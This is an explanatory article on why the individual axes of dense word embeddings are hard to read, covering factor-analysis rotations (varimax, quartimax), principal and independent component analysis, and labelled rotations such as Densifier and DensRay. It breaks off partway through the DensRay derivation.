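# Rotating word embeddings or expanding them into sparse codes to find interpretable axes

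## What the axes of a word embedding are

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words found in similar contexts have similar vectors. It relies on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption in linguistics that such words tend to have similar meanings. The vectors are short compared with the vocabulary. For example, those that Stanford University's natural language processing group posted in July 2025 cover 1.2 million words with at most 300 numbers each. Almost none of the numbers are zero, so the embedding is called dense.

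The rows of such a table can be interpreted by comparing them with each other, but the individual columns mostly have no clear meaning. On Stanford NLP's project page, the closest words to *frog* include *frogs*, *toad*, *lizard* and *litoria* (a genus of tree frogs), but the 57th number in the row for *frog* means nothing by itself. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) report in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that researchers commonly consider the individual dimensions uninterpretable. Some older tables had interpretable columns. In the Hyperspace Analogue to Language, from 1996, each column belongs to one context word, and each entry counts how often the row's word occurs near it. Such a table needs as many columns as there are context words. A dense embedding compresses the same kind of information into a few hundred columns, which no longer correspond to single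 words.

Researchers disagree about how to recover readable columns. Part of the disagreement is about what a column of a dense embedding is, which depends on how training produces the numbers.

### From counts to vectors

Much of the work on interpretable axes starts from vectors made by skip-gram, GloVe or fastText. These methods learn two vectors for each word, a word vector *w* for when it is the target word and a context vector *c* for when it appears near another target word. After training, users typically keep only the word vectors.

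Skip-gram, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013 as part of the word2vec software, learns by predicting a word's neighbours from the word. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, write its probability that word *j* appears near word *i* as

exp(wᵢ · cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wᵢ · cₖ)

The dot product wᵢ · cⱼ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so computing it for every word in a large corpus is slow. A common shortcut, negative sampling, draws a few random words for every true neighbour and adjusts the vectors to make the dot products high for the neighbours and low for the random words.

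GloVe starts from a finished table of counts. If Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i*, training makes this sum as small as it can:

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here bᵢ and b′ⱼ are single numbers that account for how common each word is, and the weight *f* drops pairs that never occur together and keeps very frequent pairs from dominating. The dot product plus these two offsets is therefore trained to match the logarithm of the number of times the words occur together. fastText extends skip-gram by building a word's vector from vectors for the letter sequences inside it, which helps with rare and inflected forms.

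People usually compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) give the usual motivation in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, which is that a vector's length matters less than its direction. If every vector has length 1, ordinary distance ranks a word's neighbours in the same order as cosine, because the squared distance is exactly 2(1 − cosine).

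### The objective leaves the coordinates open

Every training objective above depends on the vectors only through dot products between a word vector and a context vector. Stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors as the rows of a matrix C, and those dot products are the entries of WCᵀ. Now take any invertible square matrix S (any linear change of coordinates that one can undo), replace W by WS and C by C(S⁻¹)ᵀ, and multiply out:

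(WS)(C(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W S S⁻¹ Cᵀ = WCᵀ

The product and the value of the objective are unchanged, so the new table fits the text exactly as well as the old one, although every number in it may differ. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) makes this argument for word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises a table of counts directly. The argument also applies to fastText, because transforming the letter-sequence vectors and then adding them gives the same result as transforming their sum. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) works it out for skip-gram with negative sampling and finds that a K-dimensional embedding has K × K free parameters that the training text does not determine, or 90,000 for 300 dimensions.

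If S stretches one axis, the angles between word vectors change, and so do their cosines. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, observes that S preserves the cosines if and only if it is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the whole space without changing any length or angle. Carrington and colleagues correctly add that multiplying all the vectors by the same number also preserves the cosines. By their count, S has 90,000 free parameters in 300 dimensions. Rotations account for 44,850 of these, the common scale accounts for one, and the other 45,149 change the cosines.

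Steck and colleagues studied matrix factorisation models of the kind used to recommend films. They show that, under one common training objective, the axes can be rescaled so that every item's cosine with every other item is exactly zero, while the model's predictions stay the same. They prove this only for linear models, and the cosines are unique under another common objective, which penalises the size of each of the two matrices separately. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) draws the general lesson that researchers should prefer quantities that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) instead blames the training, and argues that keeping every vector at length 1 while the model learns removes the freedom to rescale axes.

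Scaling every vector to length 1 doesn't rule out rotations, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Penalizing the size of the vectors fails for the same reason, and Yrjänäinen and colleagues point out that an earlier attempt to make the skip-gram solution unique with such a penalty still allowed every rotation. They also mention that, as a consequence, averaging the word vectors over all the equally good solutions puts every word at zero, since each solution has a mirror image that fits just as well.

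One can fix the coordinates by convention. Carrington and colleagues get a unique solution by requiring, among other things, that the columns of the context matrix be orthogonal, be ordered from largest to smallest, and each start with a positive number. Yrjänäinen and colleagues freeze as many context vectors as there are dimensions, and report that it made no difference to their results which words they froze. This is reassuring for their statistics, but a choice that makes no difference to the fit can't be evidence about what the axes mean.

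### Two groups of words in a plane

A toy example shows how rotation affects the readability of an embedding's axes. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places three animals at (1, 0), three tools at (0, 1), and *saddle*, a piece of equipment for an animal, between them. We then rotate all the points by 45 degrees.

| Words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *cat, dog, horse* | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
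| *hammer, saw, drill* | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| *saddle* | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99) |

Before the rotation, the first axis is about animals and the second about tools. Afterwards, both groups have large values on both axes. *Cat* and *hammer* both have a value of 0.71 on the second axis, so a list of its highest words mixes animals and tools, with *saddle* at the top. The first axis has animals at one end and tools at the other. A reader might be able to interpret that contrast, but the axis no longer picks out either group. The cosines are unchanged: 1 between *cat* and *dog*, 0 between *cat* and *hammer*, and 0.6 between *saddle* and the animals and 0.8 between *saddle* and the tools. If the context vectors are rotated by the same 45 degrees, the training objective also keeps the same value.

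The objective also stays the same if we stretch the original table by doubling the first coordinate of every word and halving it in every context vector. But this moves *saddle* to (1.2, 0.8), which raises its cosine with the animals to 0.83 and lowers its cosine with the tools to 0.55, so its nearest neighbours are now animals instead of tools. People who care about similarity therefore have good reason to keep the cosines fixed and consider only rotations, as most rotation methods do.

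### Axes, directions and privileged bases

In this report, a *direction* is any line through the origin of the space. A *basis* is a set of directions, as many as the space has dimensions, that can be combined to form every vector in exactly one way. An *axis* is one coordinate of a representation, or one column of the table; many authors call it a dimension. A *rotation* replaces one set of perpendicular axes with another without changing any lengths, distances or cosines. By convention, the term also includes reflections.

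Directions in a word embedding can carry meaning regardless of the choice of axes, and GloVe's design relies on this. In the corpus that Pennington and colleagues used, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while for *gas* the ratio is 0.085. GloVe's training objective encodes the logarithms of such ratios as differences between word vectors, so the vector from *steam* to *ice* points towards words related to solids and away from words related to gases. Rotating the embedding rotates this vector along with all the others, so its meaning doesn't change.

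A set of axes is *overcomplete* when it has more members than the space has dimensions. For example, one could add a third axis through *saddle* to the plane above. One could then write the word in several ways, such as 0.6 of the animal axis plus 0.8 of the tool axis, or 1 of the new axis. A method that uses an overcomplete set therefore needs a rule for choosing among these descriptions, and the usual rule is to choose the one with the fewest non-zero entries.

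The remaining term, *privileged basis*, comes from research on neural networks and means a set of axes that a model's architecture or training treats differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings as its example of a representation without one. If the embedding is multiplied by a random invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse, the model computes the same result with entirely different coordinates. Many layers inside a network do have a privileged basis, often because they apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each coordinate separately. ReLU leaves *hammer* unchanged at (0, 1), but if a 45-degree rotation first moves it to (−0.71, 0.71), ReLU turns it into (0, 0.71), so the rotation changes the result. The optimiser may also create a privileged basis. In *Privileged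 Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) suspect that Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate, does this, but they don't claim to have proved it.

### Three different things to ask of an axis

A claim to have found "the" axes of an embedding could mean any of three things, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

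Whether people can name an axis depends on the readers. In the plane, they can name the animal axis but not the rotated one, even though the objective has the same value for both.

An axis is *identifiable* if the data and the method's assumptions determine it, up to order, sign and scale. The training objective alone identifies no axis of a dense embedding, but the arrangement of the words might if we add an assumption. In the toy example, a rule that prefers coordinates with as many zeros as possible would pick the original axes, which give six of the seven words a zero, over the rotated axes, which give none of them a zero. Whether real embeddings have enough structure for such a rule to work is an empirical question. An identifiable axis also need not be readable. The direction in which the word vectors vary most can be well defined and still mean nothing to anyone.

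Whether a model treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions depends on its architecture and training. If it does, the axes form a privileged basis, but they still may not be interpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that features often fail to line up with a privileged basis, and that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In their view, it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable only if the basis is privileged.

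The standard test of an axis's readability is the word intrusion test, which comes from work on topic models (programs that sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into themes). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes the version for embeddings. The experimenter takes the five highest-scoring words on one axis, adds a sixth that doesn't belong, and asks a person to find the intruder. Given *cat, dog, horse, cow, sheep* and *lemon*, nearly everyone will pick *lemon*. Given *cat, hammer, dog, saw, horse* and *lemon*, the intruder is much harder to identify, and a blind guess is right one time in six. The axis's score is the share of correct answers. This measures whether the top words belong together, which is a slightly weaker property than people agreeing on a name for them. Şenel and colleagues object that the test also takes a lot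 of work, because people have to judge every axis separately. Automatic scores avoid that work, but they don't necessarily agree with human judgments.

Researchers have taken three approaches to finding interpretable axes. The first rotates the dense embedding until its axes line up with meanings, since rotation preserves the similarities between words and may make the individual coordinates interpretable. The second builds axes for meanings chosen in advance, using labelled words or pairs of opposites such as *man* and *woman*. The third rewrites each word as a sparse combination of axes from a much larger, overcomplete set, on the view that a few hundred axes are too few for the meanings in a vocabulary.

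## Rotation without labels: varimax, principal components and independent components

An orthogonal rotation preserves the cosines, adds no columns and is easy to undo, so people can switch to a readable set of axes, if one exists, without losing anything they used the embedding for. They need only the finished embedding table, not labelled words or the training text. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) rotated 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. The scores on word similarity and analogy tests stayed exactly the same, and the top words on one of the new axes were *twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace* and *internet*.

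This approach is based on the idea that word vectors already cluster around a limited set of lines, each with its own meaning, but the embedding's axes point in other directions. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, describe the cloud of word vectors as spiky and find a meaning along each spike. If they are right, the columns of a dense embedding are unreadable only because of how its axes are oriented, and fixing them doesn't require thousands of extra axes. They acknowledge that their method can't find more meanings than the embedding has dimensions. If the cloud is round instead, no orientation is better than any other. Psychologists argued about this problem decades before word embeddings existed.

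### Simple structure

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities or attitudes, called factors. It produces a table of *loadings*, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Each loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. Rotating the factors leaves the fit to the scores unchanged, just as rotating an embedding leaves its training objective unchanged. Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that Charles Spearman and many others objected to rotation for this reason. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that every rotation fits equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

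The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the most zeros in the table, and called the result *simple structure*. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, lists the five rules that Thurstone gave in 1947:

- Every row has at least one zero.
- Every column has at least as many zeros as there are factors.
- For every pair of columns, several rows have a zero in one column but not in the other.
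- If there are four or more factors, every pair of columns has several rows with zeros in both.
- Every pair of columns has only a few rows with non-zero values in both.

For an embedding, this would mean that each word has only some of the meanings, each axis is irrelevant to many words, and no two axes pick out the same words. In real tables, the entries treated as zero are only close to zero.

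Park and colleagues illustrate the effect with a survey of engineering students. One question asked how well prepared students felt to define a problem, and another asked whether they found engineering topics interesting. Before rotation, the first question had loadings of 0.76 and −0.39 on the two factors and the second had 0.63 and 0.52, so both depended mostly on factor one. After rotation, the loadings were 0.83 and 0.15 for the first question and 0.19 and 0.79 for the second. The other four questions also loaded mainly on one factor each, so one factor is clearly about problem solving and the other about interest.

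Thurstone rotated factors by hand. Browne writes that this could take weeks or months, and that researchers used what they knew about the tests to decide where to turn the axes next. To rotate factors by computer, researchers needed an explicit score for simplicity. In 1953 and 1954, four researchers independently proposed scores that gave the same orthogonal solution, now called *quartimax*. Henry Kaiser introduced *varimax* in 1958, and it became the standard. Automation made rotation fast and repeatable, but it also removed the researcher's background knowledge from the process, which is why these methods suit an embedding with no labels.

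### The Crawford-Ferguson criterion

Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*, brought the main scores together in one formula. Write λᵢⱼ for the value of word *i* on axis *j*. In the notation of Browne and of Park and colleagues, the criterion is

f = (1 − κ) Σ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ Σ λᵢⱼ² λₖⱼ²

The first sum runs over every word *i* and every ordered pair of different axes *j* and *l*. The second runs over every axis *j* and every ordered pair of different words *i* and *k*. The number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums, and the best rotation has the lowest f.

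The first sum is the *row complexity*. Each term multiplies a word's squared values on two different axes, so it is zero unless the word is nonzero on both. A word's row complexity is therefore zero only if the word lies on a single axis.

In the toy embedding of animals and tools, the 45-degree rotation put *cat* at (0.71, 0.71). Its squared values are both 0.5, and their product is 0.25. The sum counts this product twice, once for each order of the axes, so the row complexity of *cat* is 0.5. Rotating the axes back puts *cat* at (1, 0), where its row complexity is 0. The row complexity of each of the other animals and tools also falls from 0.5 to 0. For *saddle*, it rises from 0.04 to 0.46, because its vector happened to lie near one of the unreadable axes. With κ = 0, the total for all seven words falls from 3.04 to 0.46.

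The original axes are not quite the best ones by this measure. Turning them another 1.5 degrees, so that the tool axis leans towards *saddle*, lowers the total to 0.454. One mixed word in seven hardly moves the solution, but the method can fail when most of the words are mixed. Thurstone built a similarly mixed table by computing 26 quantities from three measurements of thirty imaginary boxes. Only three of the quantities depended on a single measurement. Thurstone recovered the measurements by hand using prior knowledge, but Browne reports that varimax and other well-known automatic methods fail on this table. Words may well be more like the box quantities than like the animals and tools, since a word such as *saddle* has several aspects to its meaning.

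For orthogonal rotations, row complexity has a simple connection to fourth powers. Squaring a word's squared length gives

(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ²)² = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴ + row complexity of word *i*

Rotation can't change the left side, so any decrease in row complexity raises the sum of fourth powers by the same amount. For *cat*, the fourth powers add up to 0.5 on the unreadable axes and 1 on the readable ones. Quartimax is the rotation that maximises the sum of fourth powers over the whole table.

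The second sum in f is the *column complexity*. Each term multiplies the squared values of two different words on the same axis, so the sum is high when many words have large values on that axis. In the toy example, it falls from 21 to 18 when the axes return to the readable position.

The column term addresses a weakness of quartimax. Row complexity is also zero if every word has all of its value on the first axis, and such an axis doesn't distinguish between words. Crawford and Ferguson compared the criteria on a set of 24 psychological tests with four factors. Quartimax gave the first factor 6.25 units of variance and the others between 1.32 and 2.06, and all 24 tests had loadings of at least 0.20 on the first factor. Varimax spread the variance more evenly, with 2.36 to 3.50 units per factor. But quartimax produced more loadings below 0.20 in total, 51 compared with 42, so counting near-zero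 loadings is not enough to judge a rotation.

Each named method corresponds to a value of κ. Here *p* is the number of words and *m* is the number of axes. The last column uses the dimensions of Park and colleagues' embedding table, *p* = 306,491 and *m* = 300.

| Method | κ | Value for that table |
|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 0 | 0 |
| Varimax | 1/*p* | 0.0000033 |
| Equamax | *m*/(2*p*) | 0.00049 |
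| Parsimax | (*m* − 1)/(*p* + *m* − 2) | 0.00097 |
| Factor parsimony | 1 | 1 |

Parsimax makes the two sums contribute equally when every value in the table is the same. Park and colleagues report its κ as 0.0001, but their formula gives 0.00097. The κ values are small because an embedding has far more words than axes, and therefore far more pairs of words. Even a κ of 0.01 would put most of the weight on the columns.

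Kaiser wrote varimax in another form, which gives the same axes as κ = 1/*p* when the rotation is orthogonal. For each axis, it takes the variance of the words' squared values:

mean of λᵢⱼ⁴ − (mean of λᵢⱼ²)²

Varimax maximises the sum of these variances over the axes. An axis has high variance when a few words have large values on it and the rest are near zero. Long vectors have a disproportionate effect, because doubling a vector's length multiplies the fourth powers of its values by 16. Kaiser suggested first scaling every row to length 1, which gives rare and common words the same influence even if their vectors differ in length.

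### Oblique axes and the search for a solution

Orthogonal rotation requires every pair of axes to be at right angles. With 300 axes, that is 44,850 conditions, in addition to the 300 that fix the axes' lengths. Oblique rotation keeps only the 300 length conditions, so it has more freedom and can usually reach a lower f.

The difference matters if related meanings aren't at right angles. Suppose two equally large groups of words point in directions 60 degrees apart. Perpendicular axes can't pass through both groups. At best, they miss each by 15 degrees, which leaves every word with a row complexity of 0.125. Oblique axes can pass through both groups and reduce it to 0. But the groups now have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the usual cosine formula gives 0 instead of the original 0.5. One can recover the original cosines from the angles between the axes, but ordinary software doesn't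 do this.

Browne thinks oblique rotation is probably more appropriate in most practical situations, and Thurstone favoured it too. *Gradient Projection Factor Rotation* (Bernaards, Gilbert and Jennrich, 2026), the manual of a package for the statistics language R, gives an example from a survey about climate-friendly shopping. The survey's three factors correlate with each other at 0.53 to 0.59, and forcing them to be perpendicular spreads the loadings across factors. The case for keeping the axes perpendicular is stronger for word embeddings, because so many of their uses depend on cosines.

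No general formula gives the best rotation for 300 axes, so a program has to search for it. The gradient projection method works for orthogonal and oblique rotation, and for almost any criterion. Jennrich (2003) describes it in *Derivative Free Gradient Projection Algorithms for Rotation*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Start from some rotation matrix T, which may leave the table as it is or be random.
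2. Compute the gradient, meaning how quickly the criterion rises with each entry of T.
3. Remove the part of the gradient that would break the constraints on T.
4. Move T a short distance against what remains. The result usually violates the constraints slightly, so replace it with the nearest rotation matrix. In the oblique case, rescale each column to length 1 instead.
5. If the criterion hasn't fallen enough, halve the step and try again. If it has, return to step 2.
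6. Stop when the gradient that remains after step 3 is close to zero.

Jennrich shows how to estimate the gradient numerically by nudging each entry of T up and down, which makes it easy to try a new criterion. This takes two evaluations of the criterion per entry, or 180,000 per step for a 300-dimensional embedding, so at that size it is worth deriving the gradient by hand.

The search can stop at the wrong axes. If we remove *saddle* from the toy example and start from the unreadable axes, all six remaining words have the highest possible row complexity. The criterion is at its maximum, where the gradient is exactly zero, so the program stops immediately and returns the worst possible axes. Slightly disturbing the starting axes would prevent this, but in higher dimensions the search can also settle in a *local minimum*, a rotation that is better than all its neighbours but not the best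 overall. Bernaards and colleagues warn that local minima are common with rotation criteria, and their package can repeat the search from many random starting points and keep the best result.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) also chooses axes without labels. It first centres the table by subtracting the average word vector from every row. The first axis is then the direction in which the word vectors vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The new columns are uncorrelated, and if one keeps all of them, PCA is an orthogonal rotation of the centred table.

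PCA is useful for compression because dropping the last axes loses as little variance as possible, but it isn't designed to produce readable axes. In the toy example, the first principal component carries 98 percent of the variance and runs from the tools to the animals. It lies within one degree of the contrast axis that the 45-degree rotation produced, so PCA almost exactly restores the coordinates in which neither group had its own axis. Varimax gives each group its own axis when applied to the same words.

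Something similar seems to happen in real embeddings. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted skip-gram vectors on their principal components and saw little to characterise most of the axes, except for the top few, which mainly reflect word frequency. Frequency accounts for much of the variation between word vectors, but it is not the kind of meaning that people hope to find in an axis.

### Independent components

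Independent component analysis (ICA) starts where PCA ends. Two columns are uncorrelated if neither helps to predict the other with a straight line. They are independent if neither carries any information about the other, which is a much stronger condition. ICA looks for columns that are as close to independent as possible, in three steps:

1. Centre the table, as in PCA.
2. *Whiten* it, by finding the principal components and dividing each by its standard deviation. Every column now has a variance of 1, and no two columns correlate.
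3. Rotate the whitened table so that its columns are as far from Gaussian as possible.

Whitening makes the cloud of words equally wide in every direction, and rotating the cloud doesn't change that. Variances and correlations are therefore the same for every rotation, so the third step has to use other features of the distribution to choose one, such as how lopsided it is or how often extreme values occur.

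Maximising distance from a Gaussian makes sense because sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution (the central limit theorem). An axis that mixes several independent meanings should therefore look more Gaussian than an axis with only one. Rotating the axes to make the distributions along them less Gaussian should undo the mixing.

Yamagiwa and colleagues used FastICA, a common program for the third step. For each axis, it averages log cosh(x) over the words, subtracts the average that a Gaussian variable would have, and squares the difference. Log cosh(x) grows much more slowly than x⁴ (at x = 10, it is about 9.3, compared with 10,000), so a single extreme word has less influence on the result.

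Their main example was a 300-dimensional skip-gram embedding trained on 17 million words of English. They drew 100,000 words from the vocabulary in proportion to frequency, with repeats, and added the words the draw had missed, which gave 115,058 rows. Common words therefore counted many times in the choice of axes. FastICA doesn't determine the order of the axes or which end is positive, so they pointed the longer tail of each axis in the positive direction and sorted the axes by how skewed their values were. They then named each axis after its top word. *Ferrari* has large values on the *cars* and *italian* axes, and *kurosawa* on the *film* and *japanese* axes. When they plotted the *dishes* axis against the *cars* axis, no word had large values on both. Thurstone's fifth rule describes this pattern, although nothing in ICA refers to simple structure.

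Unlike a pure rotation, ICA changes the distances and cosines between embeddings. Its third step is an orthogonal rotation, but whitening isn't, because it stretches the directions with little variance. In the toy example, it stretches the second principal component nearly seven times as much as the first. As a result, the final axes are generally not at right angles in the original embedding. The whole procedure can be undone, so no information is lost, but only the cosines in the unwhitened table match the original ones, and varimax or another orthogonal rotation of that table preserves them.

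### The link through fourth powers

Psychologists developed varimax and signal-processing researchers developed ICA separately, but on whitened data the two methods do nearly the same thing. Every column of whitened data has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the second term in Kaiser's formula, the squared mean of the squares, is 1 for every axis under any rotation. Varimax therefore maximizes only the sum of the axes' average fourth powers.

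The *kurtosis* of a column with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power of its entries. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. A variable that is usually near zero and occasionally very large has a higher kurtosis, and statisticians call it *leptokurtic*. Varimax on whitened data thus maximises the total kurtosis of the axes, which makes it a form of ICA that uses fourth powers to measure distance from a Gaussian.

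With two axes, one can check when this recovers the right answer. Suppose that the true factors are independent, each with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of K. If we turn the axes by an angle φ away from the factors, the kurtosis of the two new columns adds up to

2K − 4 (K − 3) cos²φ sin²φ

If K is above 3, the total is highest when cos φ or sin φ is zero, so the best axes are the true factors, possibly in a different order or with their signs flipped. For example, let each factor be zero for nine words in ten, and √10 or −√10 for the rest. Its kurtosis is 10, so the total is 20 on the true axes and 13 after a 45-degree rotation. If K is exactly 3, as with Gaussian factors, the total is 6 at every angle, so the criterion can't be used to choose a rotation. If K is below 3, the total is highest at 45 degrees, so varimax picks the axes that mix the factors most. FastICA avoids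 this failure because it squares the difference from a Gaussian, so deviations in either direction count equally.

Rohe and Zeng prove a general version of this result and use it to answer the old objection to rotation. They assume that a large data table arises from hidden factors plus noise. The principal components of the noise-free table are the hidden factors after whitening and an unknown rotation. PCA can't determine that rotation because it uses only averages, variances and correlations. Varimax can determine it if the factors are independent and leptokurtic, and its estimates converge on the true factors as the table grows. Anderson and Rubin's result still holds, but it is about Gaussian factors. James Clerk Maxwell proved that independent variables keep the same joint distribution under every rotation only if they are Gaussian.

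They also give a reason for Thurstone's preference for zeros. They prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic (as long as its kurtosis exists), so a table with enough zeros meets the condition that varimax needs. On this account, simple structure makes a table easier to read and is also evidence that the rotation has found something in the data.

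Rohe and Zeng tried the method on a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the 102,660 words that occur in them. When they plotted pairs of principal components, the articles formed streaks radiating from the centre at various angles to the axes. After varimax, the streaks lay along the axes. Computing 50 components and rotating them took about two minutes on a laptop. Such methods are sensitive to outliers, and Rohe and Zeng had to discard twelve of the 50 components because a few unusual articles dominated them.

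Word embeddings meet the conditions only in part. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that most axes have a kurtosis of at least 3, which fits the condition on kurtosis. But the meanings that people would want as axes are not independent. For example, a word for an animal is more likely than other words to be about farming and less likely to be about software. ICA then returns the least dependent axes it can find, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that these match the meanings people want. Without independence, the choice of measure also affects the result, and Yamagiwa and colleagues got higher automatic readability scores from FastICA than from varimax.

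### Rotating data without structure

Getting a varimax solution is not evidence that an embedding has preferred directions, because a rotation program will find the orientation with the best score even in pure noise. Even then, a reader may well find a theme in the top five words of an axis.

Thurstone knew of this problem and used plots to deal with it. For every pair of factors, he wanted to see the points gather in two streaks along the axes. Rohe and Zeng quote his comment that a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". An embedding with 300 axes has 44,850 such plots, which is too many to inspect by eye.

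The same check can be done numerically, by comparing the score with what Gaussian data would give. Yamagiwa and colleagues used four measures of distance from a Gaussian to compare their independent components with the principal components, the embedding's original axes and a Gaussian variable. The independent components were much further from Gaussian than any of the others. This is good evidence that the cloud isn't Gaussian, but the comparison is biased towards ICA, because FastICA searched a huge number of candidate axes for high scores, while the Gaussian variable wasn't selected by a search. A fair control would run the same search on a Gaussian table of the same size.

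A search for axes with high kurtosis can find them even in data with no structure, as a rough calculation shows. In a whitened Gaussian table with 300 columns, a typical row has a length of √300, or about 17. If an axis points straight at one such row, the row's projection onto it has a fourth power of 90,000. Averaged over 115,058 rows, this raises the axis's kurtosis from 3 to about 3.8. With only 20,000 rows, the kurtosis rises to more than 7. A search can find an axis with at least this much kurtosis, so the risk is greatest for small vocabularies and embeddings with many dimensions. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) raises the related concern that analysts often use more factors as their data grow. It gives conditions under which varimax still works with many factors or with a kurtosis barely above 3, but leaves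 the exact boundary open.

Non-Gaussian data can also lack preferred axes. If word vectors pointed in random directions but differed greatly in length, the few longest vectors would produce extreme values on every axis, raising the kurtosis above 3 in any orientation. To rule this out, one could keep the length of each word's vector, randomise its direction and run the search again. The comparison with the original axes and the principal components is already a partial check, since uneven lengths would raise the kurtosis of all three sets of axes by similar amounts. Axes that score well by chance should also fail to reappear in an embedding trained on different text, but Yamagiwa and colleagues report closely matching independent components in seven languages.

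## Rotation towards a labelled property: ultradense subspaces

Varimax and ICA produce the axes first, and a reader then has to work out what each one means. With labelled words, one can first pick a property, such as whether a word is positive or negative, and then rotate the embedding until one axis measures it. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) argue for this approach in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*. They hypothesize that the information useful for any given task lies in a tiny part of the embedding, which they call an *ultradense subspace*. In most of their experiments, this subspace is a single axis out of 300 or 400.

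In an ordinary embedding, sentiment is spread over all the coordinates and mixed with topic, grammar and other properties. A program that needs only sentiment has to learn to ignore the rest, and with little training data it may fit noise instead. If a rotation gathers the sentiment onto one axis, the program can use that axis alone, and the other axes remain available for other tasks. Rothe and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that moved the word vectors to fit a semantic lexicon. That method made the embedding better at word similarity but worse at detecting syntactic relations because, unlike a rotation, it didn't preserve distances.

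### Densifier

Their method, Densifier, needs a finished embedding and a list of words that each have one of two labels. Write e_v for the vector of word *v*, and *q* for the direction of length 1 that will become the labelled axis, so the word's value on that axis is q · e_v. Densifier looks for the rotation that makes this quantity as small as possible:

−α Σ |q · (e_v − e_w)| + (1 − α) Σ |q · (e_v − e_w)|

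The first sum runs over pairs of words with different labels. It has a minus sign, so minimising this term pushes the two words apart on the axis. The second sum runs over pairs with the same label, and minimising it pulls them together. α sets the balance between the two sums, and Rothe and colleagues used 0.4 for sentiment. For a subspace with several axes, the length of the difference within that subspace replaces the absolute value.

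The search works on the full rotation matrix Q, which has *q* as one of its rows:

1. Take a small batch of word pairs and compute how the objective changes with each entry of Q.
2. Move Q a step in the direction that lowers the objective. The result, Q′, is usually no longer a rotation.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition Q′ = USVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix S only stretches or shrinks. Drop S and continue with UVᵀ, the orthogonal matrix nearest to Q′.
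4. Shrink the step size by one percent and repeat.

If the step size is too large, step 3 returns what is basically a random rotation, and if it is too small, training takes very long. Rothe and colleagues deliberately started with a large step size. Q typically jumped around at random at first, while the objective stayed about the same. The objective then fell steeply within about 50 iterations and levelled off. No run took more than five minutes.

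They rotated the same English embedding to put sentiment, concreteness and frequency on axes 1, 11 and 21, assuming that the three properties don't correlate. The choice of positions is arbitrary. The other 297 axes are also arbitrary, because any rotation among them leaves the objective unchanged. A labelled rotation therefore makes only the few chosen axes interpretable. It also requires someone to think of the property first, which is one reason researchers who look for directions in language models also train sparse autoencoders, which need no labels.

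### DensRay

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, replaced this search with an exact formula. Their one change to the objective is to square the distances. For a difference vector d = e_v − e_w,

(q · d)² = qᵀ d dᵀ q

where d dᵀ is the square matrix that contains every product of two coordinates of *d*. The direction *q* is the same for every pair, so one can move it outside the sums. If we average over the pairs, the task becomes to maximise qᵀAq, with

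A = (average of d dᵀ over pairs with different labels) − (average of d dᵀ over pairs with the same label)

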